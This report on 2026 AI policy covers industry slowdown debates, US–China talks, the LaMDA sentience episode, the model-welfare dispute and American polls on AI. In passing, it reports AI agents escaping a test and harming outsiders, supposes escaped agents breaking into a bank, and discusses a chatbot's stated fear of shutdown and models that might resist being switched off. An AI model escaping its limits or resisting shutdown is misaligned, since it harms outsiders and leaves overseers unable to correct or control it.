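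Connor Martin, a former Treasury official at the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down. But it can gain by continuing if the others slow down, and it loses customers by stopping if they don't. So each continues unless it has some assurance that the others will slow down too. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations over a trillion dollars, which made any delay expensive.

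Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale, and AI stocks fell in the following days. The delay and his promise of access for evaluators could both hurt OpenAI, so the agreement was more than talk. Musk's three words contained no commitment. According to the New Indian Express column, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company had called Trump in August and stopped a plan for the industry to regulate itself, arguing that it would entrench the top three companies.

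David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, objected that the two leading companies needed nobody's permission to slow down. He also thought that legal liability already gave them a reason to avoid dangerous systems. The columnist's answer on liability is convincing. In July the agents harmed outsiders who were not OpenAI's customers, and a court can make a company pay only after the damage is done, which helps little if the damage is very large. Sacks's point about permission is stronger. Anthropic could have slowed its own work in September and did not, although Amodei believed that the danger was 6 to 12 months away. The prisoner's dilemma explains why Anthropic didn't slow down, but that doesn't mean the decision was right.

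### What Washington and Beijing answered

President Trump rejected a slowdown. He said the United States was ahead of China and had to stay ahead, because "whoever wins AI wins". Within three days of Amodei's essay, he had called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Scott Bessent, who had called in the heads of the big banks over Mythos in April, said that if China took the lead in AI, "nothing else would matter".

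Trump's officials were willing to restrict AI when they feared that foreigners would misuse it, and had switched off two of Anthropic's models in June. They were much less willing to accept that American companies might lose control of it. Amodei had told them that AI was improving dangerously fast and that America led the field, but Trump responded only to the point about America's lead.

China dismissed Amodei's call as alarmism and a Cold War approach. The *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to exclude China from global AI governance (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The charge of holding back Chinese AI has some basis, since Amodei openly wanted tighter chip controls, but the charge of exclusion is unfair because he also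 proposed negotiating with China.

Chinese leaders had also been warning about AI for some time. In January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that a driver cannot comfortably step on the accelerator without knowing that the brakes work. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for early warning and emergency response systems. At the White House on 24 September 2026, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*.

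So Beijing seems to have objected less to the idea that AI is dangerous than to an American company's plan for dealing with it. Lorenzo Falcucci argued in a letter to the Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, that it was unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had called it a "grave danger". He cited a study showing that negative descriptions of an adversary make the public more reluctant to cooperate against a common threat, though he admitted that it had not looked at political leaders. Politer language would probably have helped a little, but it would not have removed the chip controls.

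### The Washington and Shenzhen meetings

Xi's visit to Washington ended on 25 September, less than two weeks after the other companies had backed Amodei. The essay did not bring him there, since Trump had announced the invitation in November 2025. The White House's account of the results contains three items on AI, according to Indian Defense News' *US–China Seal $30 Billion Tariff Truce, Launch Super-Intelligence Talks* (2026):

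- The two governments adopted the term "super intelligence" for the relevant technologies.
- They established a Super Intelligence Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November.
- They agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents involving super intelligence.

Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, whereas researchers usually mean AI far beyond human ability. Four days after the summit, he ordered American agencies to use the new term and to propose a definition within 60 days. Washington had therefore not yet defined the term when the two governments agreed on a channel for incidents involving super intelligence. Other parts of the summit were more specific. For example, according to the American account, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), China will import at least 10 million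 metric tons of American coal in both 2027 and 2028.

A working incident channel could still be valuable. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and entered a Chinese bank instead of Hugging Face, Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the US government and respond in kind. A quick, believable explanation could prevent that, but only if Chinese officials answered the call. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

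Trump and Xi met again in November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the APEC summit of Pacific economies. Spoken accounts of the meeting included an understanding that humans should stay involved in major military decisions, but the written statements left it out. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments had put that in writing. The Shenzhen understanding would cover much more than nuclear weapons, but without a text either government can later deny it or decide for itself which decisions are "major".

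| Subject | How firm it is | What the published terms leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Dialogue | Agreed in Washington and in the written American account | Named staff, and any decision for the talks to reach |
| Incident channel | Agreed in Washington, but still to be set up at that point | Who answers, what counts as an incident, and any duty to report one |
| Humans in major military decisions | Reported orally after Shenzhen | A text, a definition of "major", and verification |
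| Keeping AI under human control | Said by Xi at the White House | Any specific commitment |

A stronger commitment would look like one of the conventions that followed Chernobyl, which obliges a state to notify others of a nuclear accident that may send dangerous radiation across a border. The threshold is rough, but officials know what kind of event they have to report. Neither the Washington nor the Shenzhen meeting produced a comparable duty for AI.

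Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on chips for China, much as it had two weeks before the Bletchley summit in 2023. The rivalry was stronger than the cooperation, because officials can enforce chip limits, whereas the dialogue and the channel depend on both governments wanting to talk. The cooperation was a coordinated response only in the weakest sense, an information channel, and it required neither side to slow down. The security dilemma remained, since each government still had to guess what the other's companies were training.

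### An accord, a ban bill and a lawsuit

On 29 September Trump presented a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord calls on each company to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole system. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable.

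The accord is close to Amodei's first step. It also covers part of his second, because the signers agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards, but it doesn't limit the rate of progress or involve any other government. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord includes no common testing method or government-appointed auditor. Amodei had compared his evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. But a public authority employs bank supervisors, while under the accord a company chooses its own evaluator and can presumably choose a more lenient one next time. The companies could still learn from outside evaluators, and the accord leaves open the possibility of turning its terms into law.

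In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine *Reason* objected that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use.

That objection applies to any ban, because a law that covered only finished superintelligence would probably come too late. A ban therefore has to cover earlier systems, some of which are already popular products. In November Casar said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would address the danger that Amodei and the July signers had described, and ordinary users would lose less. In early December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in the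 Senate and again urged a pause and a ban. The bill has not become law, although in polls that autumn most Americans said AI was developing too fast.

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Competition law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to hold back better products, and a slowdown would delay improvements for customers who pay for the best available model.

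The plaintiffs will have to prove that there was an agreement. Several executives praised the same essay in public, but none named a rate or a date, which makes an agreement harder to prove. A detailed plan with limits on each company would be much more useful for safety but much riskier in court. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for this reason, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for sharing safety research, but it would give companies less protection if they agreed to limit how fast they improve their products.

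### Whether the United States could slow down alone

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) moved from voluntary steps to legislation. Amodei proposed laws requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. He praised the incident channel with China but wanted to keep export controls. He again rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

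The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied the next day. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead is much shorter than that, so the United States would need a deal with China. The group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Niels Bohr had also wanted the side with the lead to move first, but he asked only for a conversation, while a pause would cost American companies a great deal of money.

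How much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down depends partly on how much Chinese developers rely on American work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans. Following is easier than leading because Chinese companies can train on the answers of American models and adopt methods that others have already proved. If the Americans slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would slow down somewhat too.

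On these estimates, limits on computing power or automated research would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Holding finished models back for an extra six months might not reduce the lead, because Chinese companies would also have to wait longer to learn from the new models. The delay would give testers more time, but it would not address Amodei's main concern, because American companies could keep building stronger models in private.

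The estimates weaken Trump's argument that any slowdown would hand the lead to China. But they do not support the United States slowing down alone for many years, since even 14 months is near the lower end of the "year or two" that Amodei wanted. If Lifland is right about the time required, the talks with China matter more than anything American companies can do on their own. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

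## A machine taken for a conscious being

In June 2022, less than six months before ChatGPT's release, a Google engineer announced that one of the company's chatbots was sentient, meaning that it could feel. The other AI disclosures of 2022 to 2026 were about what a system could do or what harm it might cause. Anyone who believes that a chatbot is sentient also has to ask what people owe it.

### Blake Lemoine's evidence

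Blake Lemoine worked in Google's Responsible AI group. In the autumn of 2021 he began testing LaMDA, Google's system for building chatbots, to see whether it would produce hateful or discriminatory language. He noticed that some of LaMDA's answers were about its own rights and personhood, and he asked for more, according to *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022), the *Washington Post* story that made his claim public.

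Lemoine was impressed by a conversation about science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's third law of robotics, under which a robot must protect itself unless doing so would harm a human or break an order. Lemoine thought this law made robots slaves. LaMDA responded with a question about whether a butler was a slave. When Lemoine replied that a butler earns wages, LaMDA responded that it needed no money because it was an AI. Lemoine took this as a sign that LaMDA understood its own needs.

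In April 2022 Lemoine sent Google's executives a document called "Is LaMDA Sentient?", which included an answer from LaMDA describing "a very deep fear of being turned off". Introducing the transcript he published in June, he explained that he and a collaborator had joined several sessions together and edited some of their own questions, but never LaMDA's answers (Lemoine, 2022). But the questions affect the answers, because a language model continues whatever conversation it is given. One question assumed that LaMDA wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true.

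When Tiku tried LaMDA herself and asked whether it ever thought of itself as a person, it answered no and called itself "an AI-powered dialog agent". Lemoine told her that it had said what she wanted to hear because she had treated it like a robot. He may well have been right, but the same explanation could apply to the answers LaMDA gave him.

Lemoine, who was also an ordained priest, said he had reached his conclusion as a priest and then tried to prove it with experiments. In a post quoted by the blog A Friendly Letter, he wrote that there was no scientific evidence either way, because scientists had no accepted definition of sentience. He was right that they had none, but that doesn't make both answers equally likely.

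### Google's answer and the reaction

Two senior Google employees investigated and rejected Lemoine's claims. A spokesman said there was "lots of evidence against" sentience, and explained that such systems imitate the exchanges found in millions of sentences. LaMDA could therefore write about fear without feeling any. This removes the main reason for thinking that LaMDA had feelings, though it doesn't quite prove that it had none. That same week, one of the two employees, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, had argued in *The Economist* that such systems were moving towards consciousness.

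Google put Lemoine on paid leave on 6 June for breaking its confidentiality rules. He had spoken to a representative of a congressional committee about the company's ethics and had brought in a lawyer for LaMDA. He said in a later interview that LaMDA had asked for the lawyer and he had only made the introduction (Lodewick, 2022, *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record*). Before he lost access to his account, he emailed 200 colleagues to ask them to take care of LaMDA, but nobody replied.

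In July Google fired him for breaking its employment and data security policies, CNN (2022) reported. The company called his claims "wholly unfounded" and said LaMDA had been through 11 reviews, according to Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*. Although the official reason was leaked information, the dismissal could still discourage other employees from raising the subject.

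Kahn (2022) reports in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* that almost all AI researchers thought Lemoine was wrong. The psychologist Gary Marcus called the idea "nonsense on stilts" and pointed out that ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a therapist, had also convinced some people that it was human. The researchers then argued about who was to blame. Emily Bender, a linguist, blamed companies that advertised language models as a path to AGI. Miles Brundage of OpenAI did not think his company's statements had contributed. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had written that February that large neural networks might be "slightly conscious", which supports Bender's argument.

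*Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) also criticised the *Post* for humanising phrases, such as one about Lemoine noticing the chatbot "talking about its rights and personhood". But the story quoted several sceptics, and a reader who finished it would have known that most experts disagreed with Lemoine.

No government is known to have acted on the claim. Outsiders could not test LaMDA because Google had not released it, and there was no accepted test for consciousness. By contrast, researchers could start checking DeepSeek's claims about R1 on the day it was released.

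### What the public and AI researchers expect

The most detailed comparison of expert and public opinion is *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 825 American adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey, conducted in May 2024, defined subjective experience as having one's own point of view, from which one sees or hears things and feels, for example, pleasure or pain. Only about 6% of the invited researchers took part, but the invitation did not mention consciousness, so people with strong views on it had no special reason to accept.

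Some respondents estimated the probability that an AI with subjective experience would exist by 2024, 2034 and 2100. The median estimates were 1%, 25% and 70% among researchers, and 5%, 30% and 60% among the public. The mean estimates for 2024 were higher, at 12% for researchers and 16% for the public, because a minority in each group thought it fairly likely that such a system already existed.

The two groups disagreed more about what AI could do without subjective experience. Sixty-eight percent of the public thought an AI would need such experience to be as good a therapist as a skilled human, compared with 43% of the researchers. People who believe this and then find a chatbot's counselling excellent will have to give up the belief or conclude that the chatbot feels something.

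The Sentience Institute, an American research group, has asked about sentient AI in three waves of a national survey since 2021. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that in late 2024, 17% of 1,099 respondents believed that sentient AI already existed, 45% did not and 38% were unsure. So even before the models of 2026, about one in six Americans accepted the kind of claim that experts had ridiculed Lemoine for making.

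### Support for protection and for a ban

Dreksler and colleagues also asked what should happen if AI systems had subjective experience. The percentages below are of all respondents, including those with no opinion.

| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Public who agreed | AI researchers who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| It should have legal protection from harm and mistreatment | 48% | 57% |
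| It should have some civil and political rights | 36% | 29% |
| It should be accountable for its actions | 77% | 74% |
| Developers should never build it | 41% | 17% |
| Governments should ban it | 31% | 15% |
| Governments should regulate it now | 66% | 41% |

The public was more willing than the researchers to stop such systems from being built, but many people also wanted the law to protect the systems. These views are compatible, since someone can oppose cloning a child and still think a cloned child would deserve the same rights as any other. A ban might also appeal to people who want to spare AI systems from suffering, and Dreksler and colleagues could not separate this motive from fear for humans.

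In a Sentience Institute survey, 58% of Americans in 2021 agreed with a global ban on developing sentience in AI. Support rose to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. According to the institute, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected only about 24% for 2021. In the 2023 survey, 71% also agreed that sentient AI deserved respect, and 38% supported legal rights for it.

Much of the gap between 31% and 66% comes from how the researchers asked and counted. The Sentience Institute leaves out people with no opinion, and doing the same with Dreksler's figures raises support for a ban from 31% to about 43%. Dreksler's team recruited its public sample on the website Prolific, and when the Sentience Institute put its own question to a Prolific sample, it got 57%. Wording probably explains the remaining difference. Dreksler's respondents also saw milder options, such as regulation, which may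 have made a ban look less necessary. A politician could honestly cite either survey, so readers need to see the question to interpret the figure.

Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, tested whether believing in a machine's feelings changes how people react to it, which surveys like these cannot show. They ran four experiments with 2,702 American adults, who read about a fictional AI assistant called Corion. In one version, Corion was sentient and felt intense pleasure when a breeze cooled the room. In another, it was autonomous and switched itself on, then stopped its calculations to read about wind. Other participants read that Corion lacked one or both abilities.

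Reading about a sentient Corion, a fictional AI assistant, generally made people more concerned about the treatment of AI. Reading about an autonomous one made them see AI as slightly more harmful in all three experiments that varied autonomy, whereas sentience did so in only one of three. Sentience raised support for banning advanced AI in one experiment, lowered it in the next, and had no effect in the last and largest. On this evidence, believing that a machine can feel produces sympathy more reliably than fear, and people are more afraid of a machine that acts on its own. But participants read only a few paragraphs about Corion, and months of conversation with a real assistant may affect people differently.

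Users can become very attached to a particular AI model. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which some people treated as a friend, and brought it back for paying customers within days after users protested. People can miss a chatbot without believing it is conscious, so the protest shows only that they may defend a particular system as well as the service it provides.

### The 2026 dispute over model welfare

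On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models from 12 November. According to Business Standard, the rule covers only extreme cases and does not apply to ordinary frustration, dark themes in fiction, or research. Anthropic has said that it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning whether their treatment matters for their own sake. In 2025 it had let some of its models end persistently abusive conversations.

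Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. Dreksler and colleagues note that in 2025 he called research on their welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous". In December 2026, the technology site TechSpot reported his further claim that models will become very hard to control if developers tell them in training that their welfare matters. A model that had learned to value its own survival might indeed resist being switched off.

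This is a serious objection to some ways of training a model, but it applies less to a rule about how customers behave. Anthropic's rule burdens users very little, and it prevents some cruelty if the models can feel. It could still do harm by persuading people that the company knows its models are conscious. Microsoft and Anthropic sell competing products, and each has a commercial interest in how people see those products.

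On 30 October, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, according to Catholic World News. For example, if the law treated an AI agent as a person, a company might blame the agent for damage caused by the company's own carelessness. Most people in Dreksler's survey wanted a conscious AI to be held responsible for its actions, which could lead to the same problem unless its maker were held responsible too.

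Personhood and consciousness are separate questions in law. Companies are legal persons although nobody thinks they feel pain, and many countries protect animals from cruelty without making them legal persons. Legislators can therefore restrict cruelty to AI without letting it own property or sue. Some have already acted on personhood, including those in Utah, who in 2024 barred the state's public bodies from recognising AI, animals, plants or bodies of water as legal persons.

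### Plans for announcing alien intelligence

Astronomers who search for signals from other civilisations decided long ago how they should announce another kind of mind. In 1989 the International Academy of Astronautics adopted a declaration of principles for anyone who thinks they have found one:

1. Check that an extraterrestrial intelligence is the most plausible explanation before announcing anything publicly.
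2. Tell other research groups, so that they can check with their own instruments, and inform the national authorities.
3. Once the evidence is credible, tell astronomers worldwide, the UN secretary-general and the public, and share the data.
4. Send no reply until governments and others have consulted internationally.

A shorter version from 2010 keeps the main steps. It adds that scientists should answer journalists honestly while the checks continue, and should use the Rio Scale, which rates a claim from 0 to 10 by its importance and credibility. Neither version is legally binding.

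A leak tested the plan in December 2020, when the *Guardian* reported a strange radio signal that seemed to come from Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, before astronomers had finished checking it. In October 2021 they concluded that the signal was interference from human technology. They had failed to keep the signal secret, but the early report did no obvious damage.

Lemoine's claim could not have gone through the same steps. A second observatory can observe the same star, but outsiders could examine LaMDA only if Google gave them access. Even with access, they would not have known what to look for. When Dreksler and colleagues asked how likely people would be to recognise subjective experience in an AI, the median answer in both groups was only 60%. The fourth step is also too late for AI, because more than a billion people already talk to chatbots. Developers could still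 copy the second step by letting independent researchers examine a model before anyone announces whether it is conscious.

### Reactions to alien microbes

In *How Will We React to the Discovery of Extraterrestrial Life?* (2018), the psychologist Jung Yul Kwon and colleagues tried to measure how people would react to such news. They used software that counts words associated with positive or negative emotions and with rewards or risks. They first applied it to press coverage of past discoveries, including NASA's 1996 claim of possible fossil microbes in a meteorite from Mars. Then 501 people online wrote about how they and humanity would react if scientists announced the discovery of alien microbes. Finally, 256 others read a real newspaper article about the 1996 claim and wrote down their reactions.

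All three studies found more positive than negative language, and more language about rewards than about risks. The gap between positive and negative words was 0.98 standard deviations, which psychologists consider large. People also expected their own reactions to be more positive than humanity's. Many Americans interviewed about the atomic bomb in 1946 similarly described themselves as unworried. Officials who expect the public to panic may also be underestimating how well other people would react.

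Counting words can miss irony and context, and people who write a few sentences for a small payment may not know how they would feel if the news were real. Still, the results fit what happened in 1996, when the claim about the meteorite caused great interest and no panic. Most scientists later doubted the claim.

The results probably do not apply well to AI. A fossil microbe cannot take anyone's job, break into a bank or help one country against another. Participants who read an article about synthetic life made in a laboratory responded less positively than those who read about Mars, and AI is also man-made. Michael Varnum, one of Kwon's co-authors, later found mostly positive language in articles suggesting that 'Oumuamua, an object from outside the solar system, might be an alien spaceship. But 'Oumuamua was already leaving the solar system, whereas a powerful AI would stay, and a company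 or a government would control it, if anyone did. In Dreksler's survey, 59% of the public thought that subjective experience would make AI more dangerous to humanity.

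## What polls and experiments show about public trust

In the second half of September 2026, just after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, four polling organisations asked Americans about AI. Most people were worried and wanted companies to slow down. But most had wanted that in 2023 too, and there is little sign that any single disclosure in 2026 changed many minds.

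### Four polls in two weeks

Four pollsters have each asked about the pace of AI in a different way. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports an Ipsos poll for Reuters. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes a survey by AP-NORC, a research centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. The fourth poll is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

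| Poll | Dates and sample | Question about pace | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | Whether to slow or stop development | Most wanted to slow it, and very few wanted to stop it |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days ending 20 September, 1,277 adults | Would slowing down be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast or too slowly? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
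| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September, adults nationwide | Which of four options should US companies follow? | 47% slow down, 30% stop powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety |

Support for slowing or stopping AI development ranges from 55% to 77%, but much of the difference comes from the answer options respondents were given. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 32% were unsure or did not answer. Of those who took a side, about 81% thought a slowdown would be good.

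The results on human extinction are harder to interpret. Quinnipiac found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But in an October poll that Ipsos ran for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The results can both be right, because someone who puts the chance at 5% has good reason to be concerned but might not call the risk high. In the Ipsos poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, the danger Anthropic had warned about in April.

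*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys from 2026 to see how much the wording mattered. It uses only surveys that chose people at random, since surveys that rely on volunteers, such as YouGov's, can be badly distorted. In one volunteer poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew put the same question to a random sample, 3% did.

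Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, but the gap depended on whether people could choose a middle answer. When Ipsos gave people no middle option in October, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. When Pew offered "equally concerned and excited", 37% chose it, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. A journalist could therefore cite a good survey to report that either 42% or 9% of Americans feel positive about AI.

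### Whether the disclosures changed opinion

In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% said that AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. This was the highest share since the question first appeared in March. Two polls can differ by three points through luck alone, so statisticians compare the change with its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. If each poll had 1,277 respondents, the standard error is

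√(0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 ÷ 1,277) ≈ 0.019,

or 1.9 percentage points. The rise is about 1.6 standard errors, and statisticians usually want about two before they rule out chance.

The August sample may have been larger than Ipsos' June poll for Reuters, which interviewed 1,262 people (Ipsos, 2026), since the poll Ipsos ran from 29 July to 3 August had 4,505 (Ipsos, 2026). If the August sample was that large, the rise is 1.9 standard errors, still slightly too small to be statistically significant. Ipsos also rounds its figures, so the unrounded difference between the samples could be anywhere from two to four points. The negative share was 35% in June, according to Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, so opinion may have been slowly worsening, but the September warnings did not produce an obvious jump.

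In another survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked people, before and after the Mythos announcement, what effect AI would have on the country over ten years. Its *AI Topline* (2026) reports that 42% expected a negative effect in February and March, and its *AI W38 Topline* (2026) puts the share at 39% in June and July. This three-point fall is also about 1.6 standard errors, which is too small to show that Mythos reassured people.

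Longer poll series are more informative, and the longest is in Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). Birnbaum's *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (2026) gives Quinnipiac's figures from before the Mythos announcement.

| Answer counted | Earlier | Later | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 38% in 2022 | 52% in 2023 | ChatGPT spread, and two open letters warned about AI |
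| Pew: more concerned than excited | 50% in 2025 | 52% in June 2026 | The Mythos announcement and the US shutdown order |
| Quinnipiac: more harm than good in daily life | 44% in April 2025 | 55% in March 2026 | No disclosure on the scale of Mythos |
| Quinnipiac: more harm than good in daily life | 55% in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 | Mythos, OpenAI's escaped agents, Coxon and Amodei |
| Annenberg: negative effect on the country | 42% in February–March 2026 | 39% in June–July 2026 | Mythos and the shutdown order |

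The two large rises came in 2023 and in the year before Mythos, when people were encountering AI in their own lives. Opinion barely moved in the months with the most dramatic disclosures. This is evidence against the idea that a frightening announcement quickly turns the public against AI, but it does not prove that the disclosures had no effect. Opinion might have improved without them, and surveys cannot measure what would have happened.

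Fear of job losses is probably a better explanation for the recent rise in concern about AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 71% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%. Concern about AI has also kept rising in that age group, while among older people most of the increase came before 2024. CBS News found that people who expect AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways.

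Most Americans already saw AI as a possible threat before the warnings of 2026. In May 2023, 61% thought AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). That July, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up, in a YouGov poll described in Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). The think tank that paid for the poll favours caution, but the result is close to Quinnipiac's three years later. Although 69% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed the news about a slowdown in September 2026, many of them would already have wanted AI development to slow.

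### Safety first, but ahead of China

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, while 23% said the opposite. That same week, CBS News found that most Americans thought the country needed to develop AI faster than China. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the polls asked different questions.

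The Reuters/Ipsos poll made people choose between safety and leading in AI, while the CBS poll did not. Fox News also made people choose when it polled 1,001 registered voters in December 2025, and its result was similar to that of Reuters/Ipsos. Eight in ten preferred a careful approach, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

When AP-NORC asked people to rate each goal separately, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Republicans cared more than Democrats about competing and were less likely to think AI was developing too fast (54%, compared with 76% of Democrats).

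The wording of the Reuters/Ipsos question probably helped the safety side, because few people would oppose developing something "safely and responsibly". Quinnipiac's question mentioned a downside, and 86% would still require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. But none of these questions asked whether people would accept a slowdown that let China take the lead, which is the choice President Trump says they face. Support for that would surely be lower, but these polls don't show by how much.

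### Excitement in Asia, worry in the West

In a 2026 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous. In Japan, 47% were excited about products and services that use AI and 31% were anxious, according to Washinmura's *45% of Japanese Respondents Say AI Has Significantly Changed Their Daily Lives* (2026). Americans were the most likely to think that AI would make their country's economy worse, and Canadians, Australians and Britons were also among the more nervous. Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) found that the share of Australians who think AI's risks outweigh its benefits rose from 52% in 2024 to 64% in 2026.

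Lack of experience with AI evidently does not explain these differences. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup found wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future, a pattern Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West".

Trust in government may explain part of the contrast. In a study by the accounting firm KPMG that Axios cited in 2023, 86% of people in China and 70% in India had confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 49% in the United States and 45% in Britain. But only 47% did in Japan, where excitement still outweighs anxiety. Japan's workforce is shrinking, so people there may have less reason to fear that AI will take their jobs. Online surveys also miss many poorer and rural people in countries such as India, which probably makes those countries look more enthusiastic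 than they are.

A government that discloses a powerful AI will also face audiences abroad who doubt its motives. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, Pew asked people in 25 countries in 2025 whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. The two countries most likely to build a powerful AI are trusted less than the European Union, which lags behind them. An assurance from Washington or Beijing that a new system was safe would not convince most foreigners.

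### How people use AI that they distrust

Americans have been using AI more while their opinion of it has worsened. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 survey of 1,397 adults, reported in The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, 51% had used AI for research, up from 37% a year earlier, and 27% had never used AI, down from 33%. But only 21% trusted information from AI most or almost all of the time, about the same as the year before.

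People can use an unreliable tool sensibly if they can check the result or if a mistake would do little harm. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe, for example, can cook it and see whether it works. Trusting a chatbot's answer is also different from trusting the company that made it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and in March only 5% thought that the organisations driving AI development represented their interests.

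People also use AI despite distrusting it because they get the benefits personally, while many of the harms they fear would affect everyone. In the October ABC poll, 57% called AI bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally. A student who thinks AI will destroy entry-level jobs won't save them by writing an essay without it, and she may even feel more pressure to use it. She could reasonably vote for limits on a product she uses every day.

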